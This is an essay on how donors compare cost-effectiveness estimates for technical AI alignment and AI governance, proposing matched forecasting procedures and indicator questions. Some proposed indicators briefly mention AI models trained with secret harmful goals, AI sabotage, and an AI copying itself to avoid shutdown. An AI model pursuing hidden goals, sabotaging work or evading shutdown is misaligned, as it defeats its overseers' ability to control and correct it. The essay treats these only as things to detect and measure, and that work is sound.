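| Effective Institutions Project | Better decisions in powerful institutions | 10, or 0.1 on the commenter's reading |
| *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* | AI safety work, as a benchmark for technical research | About 4, with a range of 0.08 to 56 |
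| Jones | Anything that lowers the risk from AI | 0.0001 |

The first three estimates are within a factor of three of each other on their most favourable or central readings. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because all three come from the same small community of effective altruists, who read each other's estimates. Changing one assumption could also shift any of them by a factor of ten or more.

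Neater ranges for AI policy also circulate, and some come from wikis written entirely by language models. The creator of one such wiki, which covers AI safety organisations and interventions, warned readers that a percentage or grade without a citation might well be a guess by Claude. A basic page cost $3 to $6 to generate. Such a range can look like the result of an expert survey, especially once someone has copied it into another document without the warning, even if nobody who knows the policy has ever considered the question.

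## Does the imbalance in numbers skew the choice between the two?

A donor comparing the two fields will find dollar estimates for technical work, or for AI safety as a whole, while most governance estimates are of the chance that a treaty or law will pass. This mismatch could distort the donor's choice in at least four ways, each of which can favour either technical alignment or governance.

### A number beside a description

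The best evidence that numbers sway choices comes from psychology. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) report 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants in *Does counting change what counts?* In a typical one, people chose between two options, each with one advantage over the other, and the researchers randomly varied which advantage they described with a number. One choice was between an expensive hotel with a high rating and a cheaper one with a lower rating. The share of people who chose the better-rated hotel was 51.6% when the ratings were numbers and the prices were rows of cash symbols, but 33.0% when the prices were numbers and the ratings were rows of stars.

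The same thing happened when people made real donations to charity. The effect was weaker in people who felt less comfortable with numbers, so donors who enjoy reading cost-effectiveness estimates may be especially prone to it. Chang and colleagues think it occurs because numbers are easier to compare. They also checked whether people took a number as a sign that the attribute mattered more, and found no evidence of that.

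In these experiments, choices shifted towards the option that did better on the attribute given as a number, so having more numbers doesn't by itself favour a field. Someone who sees a 50% chance of solving alignment next to a 16% chance of a treaty will probably lean towards technical work. But spending figures exist for both fields, and someone who sees those next to verbal descriptions of each problem's difficulty will probably lean towards the field with less money, usually governance.

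Often only one side has a number, as with the 340 research years per million dollars for undergraduate stipends. The experiments are a poor guide to that case, because participants had the same kinds of information about both options. A single number might reassure a donor, or it might have little effect without another to compare it with.

In an experiment about which employee to promote, putting a number on only one attribute shifted people's choices compared with describing both in numbers or both in words. If that holds for AI funding, donors could remove the skew either by filling in the missing numbers or by ignoring the ones they have.

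### Deadlines and vague success

Governance forecasts usually have a deadline and resolution criteria, so a 16% chance of a US–China treaty by 2030 is plainly low. "Solving alignment" usually has neither, which favours technical work because an optimist can imagine any degree of success at any date.

Technical alignment loses that advantage when the questions are equally precise. The Metaculus forecasts for solving the control problem before weak AGI and for an OpenAI announcement on superintelligence alignment were both 1%, lower than the probability given for the treaty. The deadlines differ, so this doesn't show that governance has better prospects, but it suggests that much of the optimism about alignment depends on imprecise questions.

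Even specialists disagree about what could lead to success. In memos for the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in existential risk work, some attendees treated handing alignment research to AI systems as a workable strategy. Others doubted that it was much more than building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

Vagueness about what success requires can also favor governance. Dickens, in *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps* (2025), thinks both kinds of work will probably fail but is more hopeful about policy. One of his reasons is that people understand alignment well enough to know they are nowhere near solving it, while it is less clear what it would take to get good regulations. He also has firmer reasons, including public support for regulation and the fact that only a veto stopped California's SB 1047.

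A precise question can also make success look too likely if its criteria are easy to meet. More than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%, but the question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast but think the definition is too weak for the answer to matter much for policy. The forecasts for federal AI legislation have the same problem, since one minor safety requirement could be enough for a yes.

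### Credit for partial success

A treaty either comes into force or it doesn't, and forecasters score it that way. A technique that catches half of a model's deceptive answers gets credit for half. This also favours technical work, and Lifland's estimates for the AI 2040 scenario give a rough idea of how much it could leave out. Three of his plans involve a government gaining time for safety work: a verified international slowdown (Plan A), US sabotage of China's AI programme (Plan B) and domestic regulation (Plan C+). Multiplying the midpoint of each plan's odds by the amount it lowers takeover risk, compared with companies racing at nearly full speed, gives:

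> Plan A: 9% × 47 points = 4.2 points
>
> Plan B: 11.5% × 25 points = 2.9 points
>
> Plan C+: 16.5% × 20 points = 3.3 points

Someone who counted only the international agreement would credit governments with 4.2 of these 10.4 points, or about 40%. Many advocates of governance wouldn't want credit for Plan B's sabotage, but even with Plan B excluded, the agreement accounts for only 56% of the remaining points. These shares are rough.

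A weak law may also lead to a stronger one. Dickens briefly reviewed historical cases and got the impression that this happened more often than not. The first environmental protections, for instance, were weak, and later ones strengthened them. He also found examples of the opposite. If AI follows the same pattern, a modest reporting law is worth more than its direct effect on risk, and a forecast about a strong treaty doesn't capture any of that value.

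Technical research can be the option that gets no credit for partial success. In Dickens's model from *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), a method that makes AI somewhat safer without solving alignment counts for nothing, because a grant helps only if it changes whether alignment is solved. By default, Dickens assumes a 50% chance that solving alignment costs between $1 billion and $1 trillion. If he raises the lower figure to $10 billion, the value of extra research drops to about zero. If the model gave credit for partial solutions, its estimate would be unlikely to change so abruptly.

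People disagree about whether partial solutions in AI deserve that credit. If a method that works on today's models fails completely on a superintelligence, Dickens's assumption is more accurate than it looks.

### Counting the same benefit twice

A low estimate of AI risk can look like confidence in alignment research even when the forecaster is relying on governments to respond sensibly, as Carlsmith partly was. Anyone who attributes the whole chance of a safe outcome to research leaves out governance's contribution.

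One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor used asteroids to explain the problem. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would try to divert it, so a forecast that allows for this gives a lower chance of extinction. It would be a mistake to conclude from that forecast that nobody needs to divert asteroids. A forecaster can avoid the mistake by estimating the risk as if nobody would act. The reader saw no equivalent for AI, because AI wouldn't exist without human action, and companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product.

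Invented figures show how the double counting works. Suppose takeover risk depends on whether a new safety technique exists and whether a law makes companies use the best technique available:

| | No such law | Law in force |
|---|---|---|
| No new technique | 30% | 28% |
| New technique | 27% | 20% |

An alignment researcher who assumes the law is in place will say the technique lowers the risk by 8 points, from 28% to 20%, though it would lower the risk by only 3 points without the law. An advocate who assumes the technique is in use will say the law lowers the risk by 7 points, though it would lower the risk by only 2 without the technique. Their claims add up to 15 points, but the law and the technique together lower the risk by only 10.

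Advocates of governance make this kind of claim as readily as technical researchers do. *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* argues that research matters only if frontier companies use the results, and that every advance is optional until a law requires it. That may well be true, but there must also be a technique for the law to require. Research and lobbying therefore depend on each other, and the argument would support spending the next dollar on lobbying only if lobbying were scarcer than research.

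### What specialists say they would fund

A survey of attendees before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security suggests that the available numbers don't drive people's choices. If they did, the people who know them best would probably favour technical work. In February 2026, 58 attendees each picked up to three of 14 sub-fields as most needing significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US–China relations were the most popular. Technical AI safety research came tenth, picked by 15%. If everyone had picked three at random, each sub-field would have been picked by about 21%.

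The respondents had no comparable estimates of how likely governance and technical alignment were to succeed. In the survey, they estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 (the median answer was 25%), but were not asked for either field's chance of success. Many may have chosen governance because they thought it was short of resources, as one respondent explicitly did when rating broader categories of risk.

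Some of the support for governance may also have come from concern about people using AI to seize power, rather than about takeover by misaligned AI. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), respondents rated how resources for each problem should change. The average was +0.78 for preventing people from using AI to seize power and −0.14 for work on takeover by misaligned AI, the latter mainly because of respondents who expected AGI after 2032. Technical alignment does little to stop a dictator whose AI follows orders, so anyone who worries mostly about dictators has good reason to prefer policy.

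Readers criticised the results, mostly over who had been invited. The survey covered only the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers publicly. One commenter said the organisers had selected heavily for people with the views of one circle within effective altruism. The commenter also said widely read memos at the event had emphasised the danger of human takeover, so the survey partly measured the memos' influence. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos.

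Another commenter named several groups with different outlooks, including MIRI, PauseAI and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought that about half of these groups had been decently represented. The direction of any bias from the gaps is hard to tell, because more people from PauseAI would probably have raised support for advocacy, while more academics might have raised support for research.

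The rating questions were also ambiguous. They asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to each risk "on the current margin". One commenter suspected that some people had voted to expand everything, while others had assumed a fixed total and felt they had to cut something. That might explain the −0.14. The sub-field question is less open to this problem because everyone was limited to three choices, but it still shows only where people want extra resources to go. A respondent could think technical research had the better chance of success but leave it out because they believed it already had enough money.

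### Where the people and money are

Staffing figures don't suggest that the lack of estimates has held governance back either.

| | Technical | Governance and other non-technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff, 2022 | about 300 | about 100 |
| Full-time staff, September 2025 | about 600 | about 500 |
| Grants, 2023 | $24.6 million | $18.4 million |

The technical share of the workforce fell from 75% to 55% in three years. According to grant figures compiled in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, governance grants grew from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Governance got this money without any good estimate of what it would achieve. Grants had already nearly tripled in 2022, though ChatGPT, which is often given as the reason for the growth, came out only at the end of that year.

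These totals are rough. The staff count covers people at organisations that work on AI safety, so it misses many university researchers. It also includes 25 people at a Cambridge research centre where, according to one staff member, perhaps only a quarter of the work is relevant to advanced AI. Correcting for both would increase the technical side's lead. Some organisations also belong on both sides, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which accounts for 50 of the technical staff and 25 of the non-technical staff.

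More recent funding is harder to divide between technical and governance work. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026. The bulletin doesn't split these amounts between the two kinds of work, and it calls many of its numbers best guesses. Government money is also hard to classify, because much of it pays for testing models for dangerous abilities, which is technical work that officials then use to make policy.

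*An Activist View of AI Governance* estimates that there are three governance researchers for every advocate. If that ratio held for all 500 non-technical staff, about 125 would be advocates, compared with 600 people in technical work. The claim that "policy" is neglected is therefore much stronger for campaigning and drafting laws than for governance as a whole.

### From poor odds to a choice

Hardly anyone seems to have argued in print that governance's poor odds are a reason to fund technical work. Greenblatt came closest in 2025, advising people to concentrate on plans that need little political will, and based that advice on the chance of takeover under each plan. A commenter on *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* thinks people commonly reason this way without saying so, putting their money and energy into research because they believe policy is less tractable.

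The commenter calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because policy becomes less tractable when fewer people work on it. Estimates of a policy's chance of adoption are especially prone to this, since forecasters factor in how much campaigning they expect. A funder may read a 16% forecast as fixed when it could partly reflect other funders' decisions. We can only guess how large this effect is, and it could be small for a treaty that depends on two presidents.

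Arguments for favoring policy over technical research are easy to find. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Dickens says he used to be even more pessimistic about policy than about technical research. He changed his mind as worries about extinction became fairly mainstream and SB 1047 won wide support. By November 2024, he was 80% confident that policy was the better approach, and he planned to donate $40,000 that year, including $30,000 to PauseAI US.

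Dickens made his choice before he estimated the numbers. He writes that if the model's result had contradicted his beliefs, he would have changed the model, and that he would have changed his beliefs only if he had found no reasonable way to make the two agree. He is unusually candid about this, and other people's models may well have been built the same way. Sempere's review found that funders mostly rely on intuition anyway, which limits how much a missing estimate can mislead them.

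By 2025 Dickens's case rested mainly on neglect. The executive summary of *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps*, a Rethink Priorities report, puts funding for getting safety measures adopted at less than 10% of funding for research. That figure comes from "quick estimates", and Dickens says in the report that he made no serious attempt to measure the two amounts.

*Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* relies on spending too. It compares the more than $100 million the AI industry spent lobbying the US government in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by the largest AI safety group that can lobby without limit. It also counted only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient Giving's AI fund made that year, based on a search for the word "policy". A commenter then listed several more, each over $1 million, and the author admitted that the search had not been a robust method.

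Figures like these show that a field has little money, but not what more money would do. If the largest safety group doubled its lobbying budget, the industry would still outspend it by about 160 to 1. More spending might also draw more opposition, since Baumgartner and colleagues found that well-funded campaigns tend to attract well-funded opponents. Of these arguments, only Dickens's model includes an estimate of how much an extra dollar spent on either kind of work would lower the risk.

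### Would more numbers make the choice worse?

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably see little point in filling the gap. They argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of human extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate that of a large asteroid impact from physics and a record of small impacts. Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory, which leaves only personal judgement. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while half of the superforecasters put it at 0.38% or less.

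A forecaster's good track record is weak evidence of accuracy on such events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who is identical but never goes below 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They also think people trust a risk estimate more when it has a number attached, even if the number is a guess. A new figure for governance's effect on takeover risk would be such a guess, and by their argument it would make the comparison look more precise without improving it.

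The objection applies to some estimates more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts of existential risk in public policy, where governments owe citizens a justification, but they accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers, which would include donors. They also support forecasting events that people can define clearly and check, so they could accept a well-written question about whether a law will pass. Their criticism applies most strongly to estimates of how much that law would lower the chance of a takeover.

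Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One reader replied that uncertainty weakens this claim too, since it is hard to see how they can be confident about it if nobody can estimate the risk. The same reply applies to a donor who refuses to estimate, because the donor still has to choose where to give the money. Suppose the donor gives $10 million to research, believing it will lower takeover risk by 3 basis points. On Greenblatt's newer figures, each percentage point added to the chance of a strong international agreement lowers the risk by 26 basis points. If the donor's only aim is to lower the risk, giving to research makes sense only if the same $10 million would have raised the chance of an agreement by less than about 0.12 percentage points.

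The decision depends on that figure, though the donor may never have thought about it. It is only an upper limit, so it commits the donor to much less than a published estimate would. A donor who has no idea whether a campaign would add 0.001 points or 0.05 can still reasonably choose research, because both values are below the limit. If the donor's guesses run from 0.01 to 1, the campaign's effect is the estimate that most needs work.

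## How could a matched pair of estimates be produced?

A donor whose guesses about a campaign's effect range from 0.01 points to 1 point can't narrow that range much by reading published forecasts. But two or three organisers with about 15 paid respondents could produce a matched pair of estimates in a couple of months. The estimates would still be judgements, but the same people would be judging how much the same amount of money would change the same outcome for both fields.

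### A procedure for a small team

1. Fix one outcome and one date, for example an AI takeover before 2050, and write down what counts as a takeover.
2. Fix one unit of effort, such as $100 million over three years on top of what funders already plan to spend. Describe a technical push and a governance push of that size, including whom each would employ.
3. Recruit technical researchers, governance specialists and generalist forecasters in equal numbers, and ask all of them about both pushes.
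4. Ask for the risk in four futures: with neither push, with only the technical one, with only the governance one, and with both.
5. Ask about each link in both chains: how likely a technique or rule is with and without the money, how likely companies or states are to use or obey it, and what the risk would be in either case. Ask once assuming that the other push goes ahead and once assuming that it doesn't.
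6. Have respondents write down their reasons, read one another's, and answer again by themselves.

The definition in step 1 can affect the estimates more than any later step. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of structured debate in 2023 between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. When the organisers asked about a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%.

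In step 2, respondents should imagine that a coin toss decides whether the funder pays for each push. This avoids the confounding described earlier.

Step 5 needs five numbers for each of the two chains, both with and without the other push, which makes 20. The four futures bring the total to 24. At 20 minutes each, these would take each person eight hours, and experts may be reluctant to spend that long. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar exercise in which experts were happy to suggest questions but much less keen to put numbers on them.

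Written reasons let forecasters try out each other's reasoning as well as check the answers. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that one person can borrow another's chain of steps, fill in their own probabilities and calculate the overall probability. If a governance specialist and an alignment researcher do this with each other's chains, they can find the step they disagree on.

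Participants may not resolve their disagreement. In the eight-week debate, the typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31, yet the sceptics' median risk estimate moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. The organisers shouldn't average such groups. If everyone thinks the technical push would remove a tenth of the risk, the sceptic's answer is 0.012 percentage points and the worried participant's is 2, so the average would reflect almost nothing but the worried group's view. It is better to calculate the ratio of the two pushes' effects for each person, then report the spread of those ratios.

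### Why the two can't be estimated separately

Step 4 asks about four futures because each push changes what the other is worth. The risks below are invented, and much larger than anything $100 million is likely to buy:

| | No extra technical work | Extra technical work |
|---|---|---|
| No extra governance work | 40% | 32% |
| Extra governance work | 34% | 20% |

Technical work alone lowers the risk by 8 points (40 − 32), but it lowers it by 14 if the governance push is already under way (34 − 20). Governance work alone lowers it by 6 points (40 − 34), and by 12 if the technical push is already under way (32 − 20). The two smaller figures add up to 14 points and the two larger ones to 26, while the joint effect is 20.

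The links in the chain can explain the difference. Suppose the technical push raises the chance of a working technique from 0% to 50%, and using the technique lowers the risk by 32 points. If there is a 50% chance that companies use it, the push is worth 8 points:

> 0.5 × 0.5 × 32 = 8

If the governance push raises the chance of use to 87.5%, the same research is worth 14:

> 0.5 × 0.875 × 32 = 14

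An alignment researcher working alone would have to guess the chance of use, and that guess is mostly about governance.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the joint 20 points between the two. It takes each order in which the pushes could arrive, notes how much each one adds when it arrives, and averages:

> Technical work: (8 + 14) ÷ 2 = 11 points
>
> Governance: (6 + 12) ÷ 2 = 9 points

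The two shares add up to 20, and neither side can increase its share by claiming to have come last. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) recommends dividing credit this way rather than by counterfactual impact, the difference one party makes given what everyone else does, because counterfactual figures can mislead when several parties are involved.

Suppose one funder is considering technical work and another is considering governance, and each could remove 9 points of risk by spending the same money on something else. Technical work alone would remove 8 points and governance alone would remove 6, so if each funder assumed the other would do nothing, both would choose the alternative. Their alternatives would remove 18 points in total, but technical work and governance together would have removed 20. The funders can avoid this mistake by talking and evaluating the two efforts as one purchase.

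A funder who can't arrange that still shouldn't use the Shapley value to decide where the next grant goes. If nobody else will fund either push, technical work adds 8 points and governance adds 6. If others have already committed to the technical push, governance adds 12, but the table has no figure for the alternative, a second technical push. The Shapley value of 11 for technical work equals its expected effect only if the funder thinks there is a 50% chance that someone else will pay for governance. That value is also for the whole $100 million, so it doesn't show how much an extra $1 million would add.

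In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Sempere later called Shapley values "even more impossible" to measure than the results of a randomised trial, because nobody can rerun history with different sets of participants. The procedure above estimates them from respondents' guesses about four futures rather than measuring them.

### How well the methods work

Those guesses are conditional forecasts, which people find hard. Forecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' survey often gave contradictory answers at first. For example, someone who gives a 40% chance of an event and a 10% chance of extinction if it happens can't consistently put the overall chance of extinction below 4%. The researchers checked for such contradictions and asked people to revise their answers.

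For four of the questions, McCaslin and colleagues also asked superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of yes and no. The form made each person's probabilities add up to 100% and displayed the overall risk their answers implied. A team could use the same layout for the four futures in step 4. The layout may change people's estimates, though it isn't clear whether it improves them. Two of the seven respondents ended with a total risk estimate about four times their earlier one, perhaps because they had thought through the scenarios or because of events in the months between the surveys.

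The eight-week debate came fairly close to a matched pair of conditional effects. The worried participants gave these median forecasts:

| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Risk of catastrophe by 2100 if it does | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alignment solution | 5% | 2% | 24% |
| AI regulation | 36% | 18% | 28% |

The alignment solution makes more than twice as much difference as regulation, 22 points against 10, but regulation is seven times as likely. Multiplying each difference by the chance of the event gives about 1.1 points for alignment and 3.5 for regulation. The comparison is suggestive, but the medians in one row may come from different people, and the regulation figures are probably confounded. The sceptics' median risk hardly depended on either event. Nobody asked about both events together, or about how extra money would change the chance of either.

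### Questions that would change people's minds

Nobody will know the final outcome for decades, so a team also needs questions that resolve early. Forecasting trees are one way to find them. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking what events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the responses into 75 forecast questions. Eight superforecasters then scored some of these by how much learning the answer would change their estimate of extinction risk on average, weighting each possible answer by its probability.

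Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting platforms. A popular question on alignment, whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved superintelligence alignment, scored 0.28% of the maximum, meaning what a forecaster would gain by learning the final outcome itself. One on governance, whether the US would limit computing power before 2050, scored 0.13%. Neither is a good test of its field. The governance question, for example, would resolve yes if a single town capped the computer hardware available to one company.

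The experts, a separate group of 11, found some alignment questions far more useful than the superforecasters did. They gave 15% of the maximum to the question of whether the world would still have no aligned AGI by 2070, while the superforecasters gave it 0.4%. Only four to eight people answered each question, and no difference between individual questions was statistically significant.

The scores were also unstable. Most of the superforecasters had answered the same questions two months earlier, spending a minute on each instead of 20. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between their two sets of scores was only 0.03, though scores for the later questions were much more consistent. Some wording had changed in between, so this isn't a clean test of consistency, but it is a good reason not to rely on snap judgements and to have respondents repeat at least a few answers a month later.

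Even a good early question settles little of the disagreement. One of the best in the eight-week debate was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would be expected to shrink a typical disagreement from 22.7 points to 21.5. Indicators that resolve within two years will probably help correct individual links in the chains long before they lead people to agree on the total. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) now lets anyone forecast the four most informative questions from the interviews and how each would change the risk of extinction.

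### Comparing grants and scoring forecasters

Some people can say which of two grants is better, and by how much, even if they can't say how many basis points either is worth. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* describes asking several people for such comparisons and using them to place all the grants on one scale. The organisers can check the answers for consistency. For example, someone who values a policy fellowship at three times a research workshop, and the workshop at twice a prize, should value the fellowship at six times the prize.

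The list should mix technical and governance grants, or it will produce two separate scales that can't be compared. At least one grant also needs a full estimate in basis points to anchor the rest, so any error in that estimate carries over to all of them. But the ratio between two grants' estimates doesn't depend on the anchor, and a donor choosing between the fields mainly needs the ratio.

The organisers can give more weight to people who predict well, but only on the kinds of question those people have been tested on. For questions that won't resolve in time, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn points for predicting what other forecasters will say. This method can be used to forecast the effects of policies, and it gives people a reason to think carefully, but a group that shares a mistake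 will score well for predicting it.

Respondents should also give a low and a high figure for each link, because a single number would hide how much they don't know. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. A campaign's effect on legislation is uncertain in a similar way, and a funder can use the width of the range to judge whether it is worth paying to find out more.

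### Indicators for the next two years

The draft questions below would all run from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028. They follow the chains, so each technical question has a governance counterpart. The six developers are the same throughout, and the organisers would name them at the start.

| Technical question | Resolves yes if | What a yes would show |
|---|---|---|
| Does extra money produce results? | A funder chooses by lottery among 80 similar research proposals. Reviewers who don't know which ones won find that the winners have at least 50% more findings that others have reproduced. | Funding adds research that wouldn't have happened anyway |
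| Can auditors find hidden goals? | An outside body prepares 20 versions of a frontier model, ten of them trained to pursue a secret harmful goal. Auditors catch at least nine and wrongly accuse at most one. | Detection works on planted goals, though perhaps not on goals that arise by accident |
| Does a fix survive the next model? | A training method cuts a named kind of sabotage by 90% in one frontier model and, without redesign, in the same developer's next one. An outside laboratory runs both tests. | Success on today's models says something about stronger ones |
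| Do companies use what works? | At least four of the six developers publish results from the same outside alignment test before releasing their strongest model. | Methods spread beyond the company that invented them |

| Governance question | Resolves yes if | What a yes would show |
|---|---|---|
| Does extra money change votes? | A campaign group chooses 100 of 200 state legislators by lottery for repeated briefings. Those it briefs support a list of AI safety bills at a rate at least 5 percentage points higher. | Advocacy moves legislators who wouldn't have moved anyway |
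| Does a rule pass and last? | On the final day, a US federal law or regulation in force requires outside testing of frontier models before release. | Binding rules can survive courts and changes of policy |
| Could an agreement be checked? | US and Chinese government bodies both confirm a joint trial of a method for verifying how an AI data centre uses its chips. | A verified slowdown is more realistic than the treaty forecasts suggest |
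| Do companies obey? | At least four of the six developers pass a published outside audit of their duties under SB 53 or the EU AI Act. If nobody publishes an audit, the answer is no. | A law on paper changes what companies do |

The lotteries matter most because they test the link that almost every published estimate leaves out. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* considers trials of whether lobbying gets laws passed, but rejects them because there are too few cases. Counting legislators instead of laws gives a larger sample, though 200 legislators may still be too few to detect a small effect reliably. Winning a legislator's vote also doesn't change the law if the bill fails. Where a lottery isn't possible, a fellowship programme could compare applicants who just got in with those who just missed. This would work equally well for research and policy fellowships.

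Before the questions open, respondents should give the chance of a yes and say what they would think of each push after either answer. These numbers have to agree with their current view. Someone who gives the briefings a 30% chance of working, and would then value the governance push at 12 basis points instead of 6, must value it at 7.8 now:

> 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.8

If the briefings work and the same person still says 7.8 at the end of 2028, they should explain why to the organisers. The organisers should also adjust the thresholds until most respondents put the chance of a yes between 10% and 90%, since no one learns much from a question with an obvious answer.

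### When a push makes things worse

A push can also raise the risk, so the form has to accept negative numbers. Suppose one respondent is sure that the governance push would lower the risk by 4 basis points. Another thinks it has a 70% chance of lowering the risk by 10 basis points and a 30% chance of raising it by 10. Both expect an average fall of 4 basis points, but the second would pay a good deal to learn which kind of policy the money would produce. The form should ask for the average, the chance of harm, the size of that harm and how it would happen.

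The same goes for the technical push. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* raises the possibility that the AI safety community has done net harm by drawing investors' attention to how powerful AI could become. It also notes that people from a closely related community were involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

An average can be positive even when one of the numbers in it is negative. Suppose that in the invented table governance alone raises the risk from 40% to 42%, perhaps because the law forces companies to adopt a safety method that doesn't work yet. Governance is then worth −2 points by itself and still worth 12 after the technical push, so its Shapley value is 5. A funder who saw only the 5 might pay for the law first and raise the risk.

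An indicator's effect can also change sign. In McCaslin and colleagues' study, the absence of aligned AGI by 2070 raised the experts' estimate of extinction risk by about half but lowered the superforecasters' by about a fifth, probably because they took it as evidence that there would be no AGI at all. Passing the federal testing rule could be just as ambiguous if the law also cancelled stronger state rules. Respondents should say in advance whether each answer would raise or lower their estimate, and what would reverse that effect. If the law then passes with such a clause and someone's estimate changes from a fall of 5 basis points to a rise of 2, the organisers should record the new figure as −2, with the date and the reason, and keep the old one beside it.
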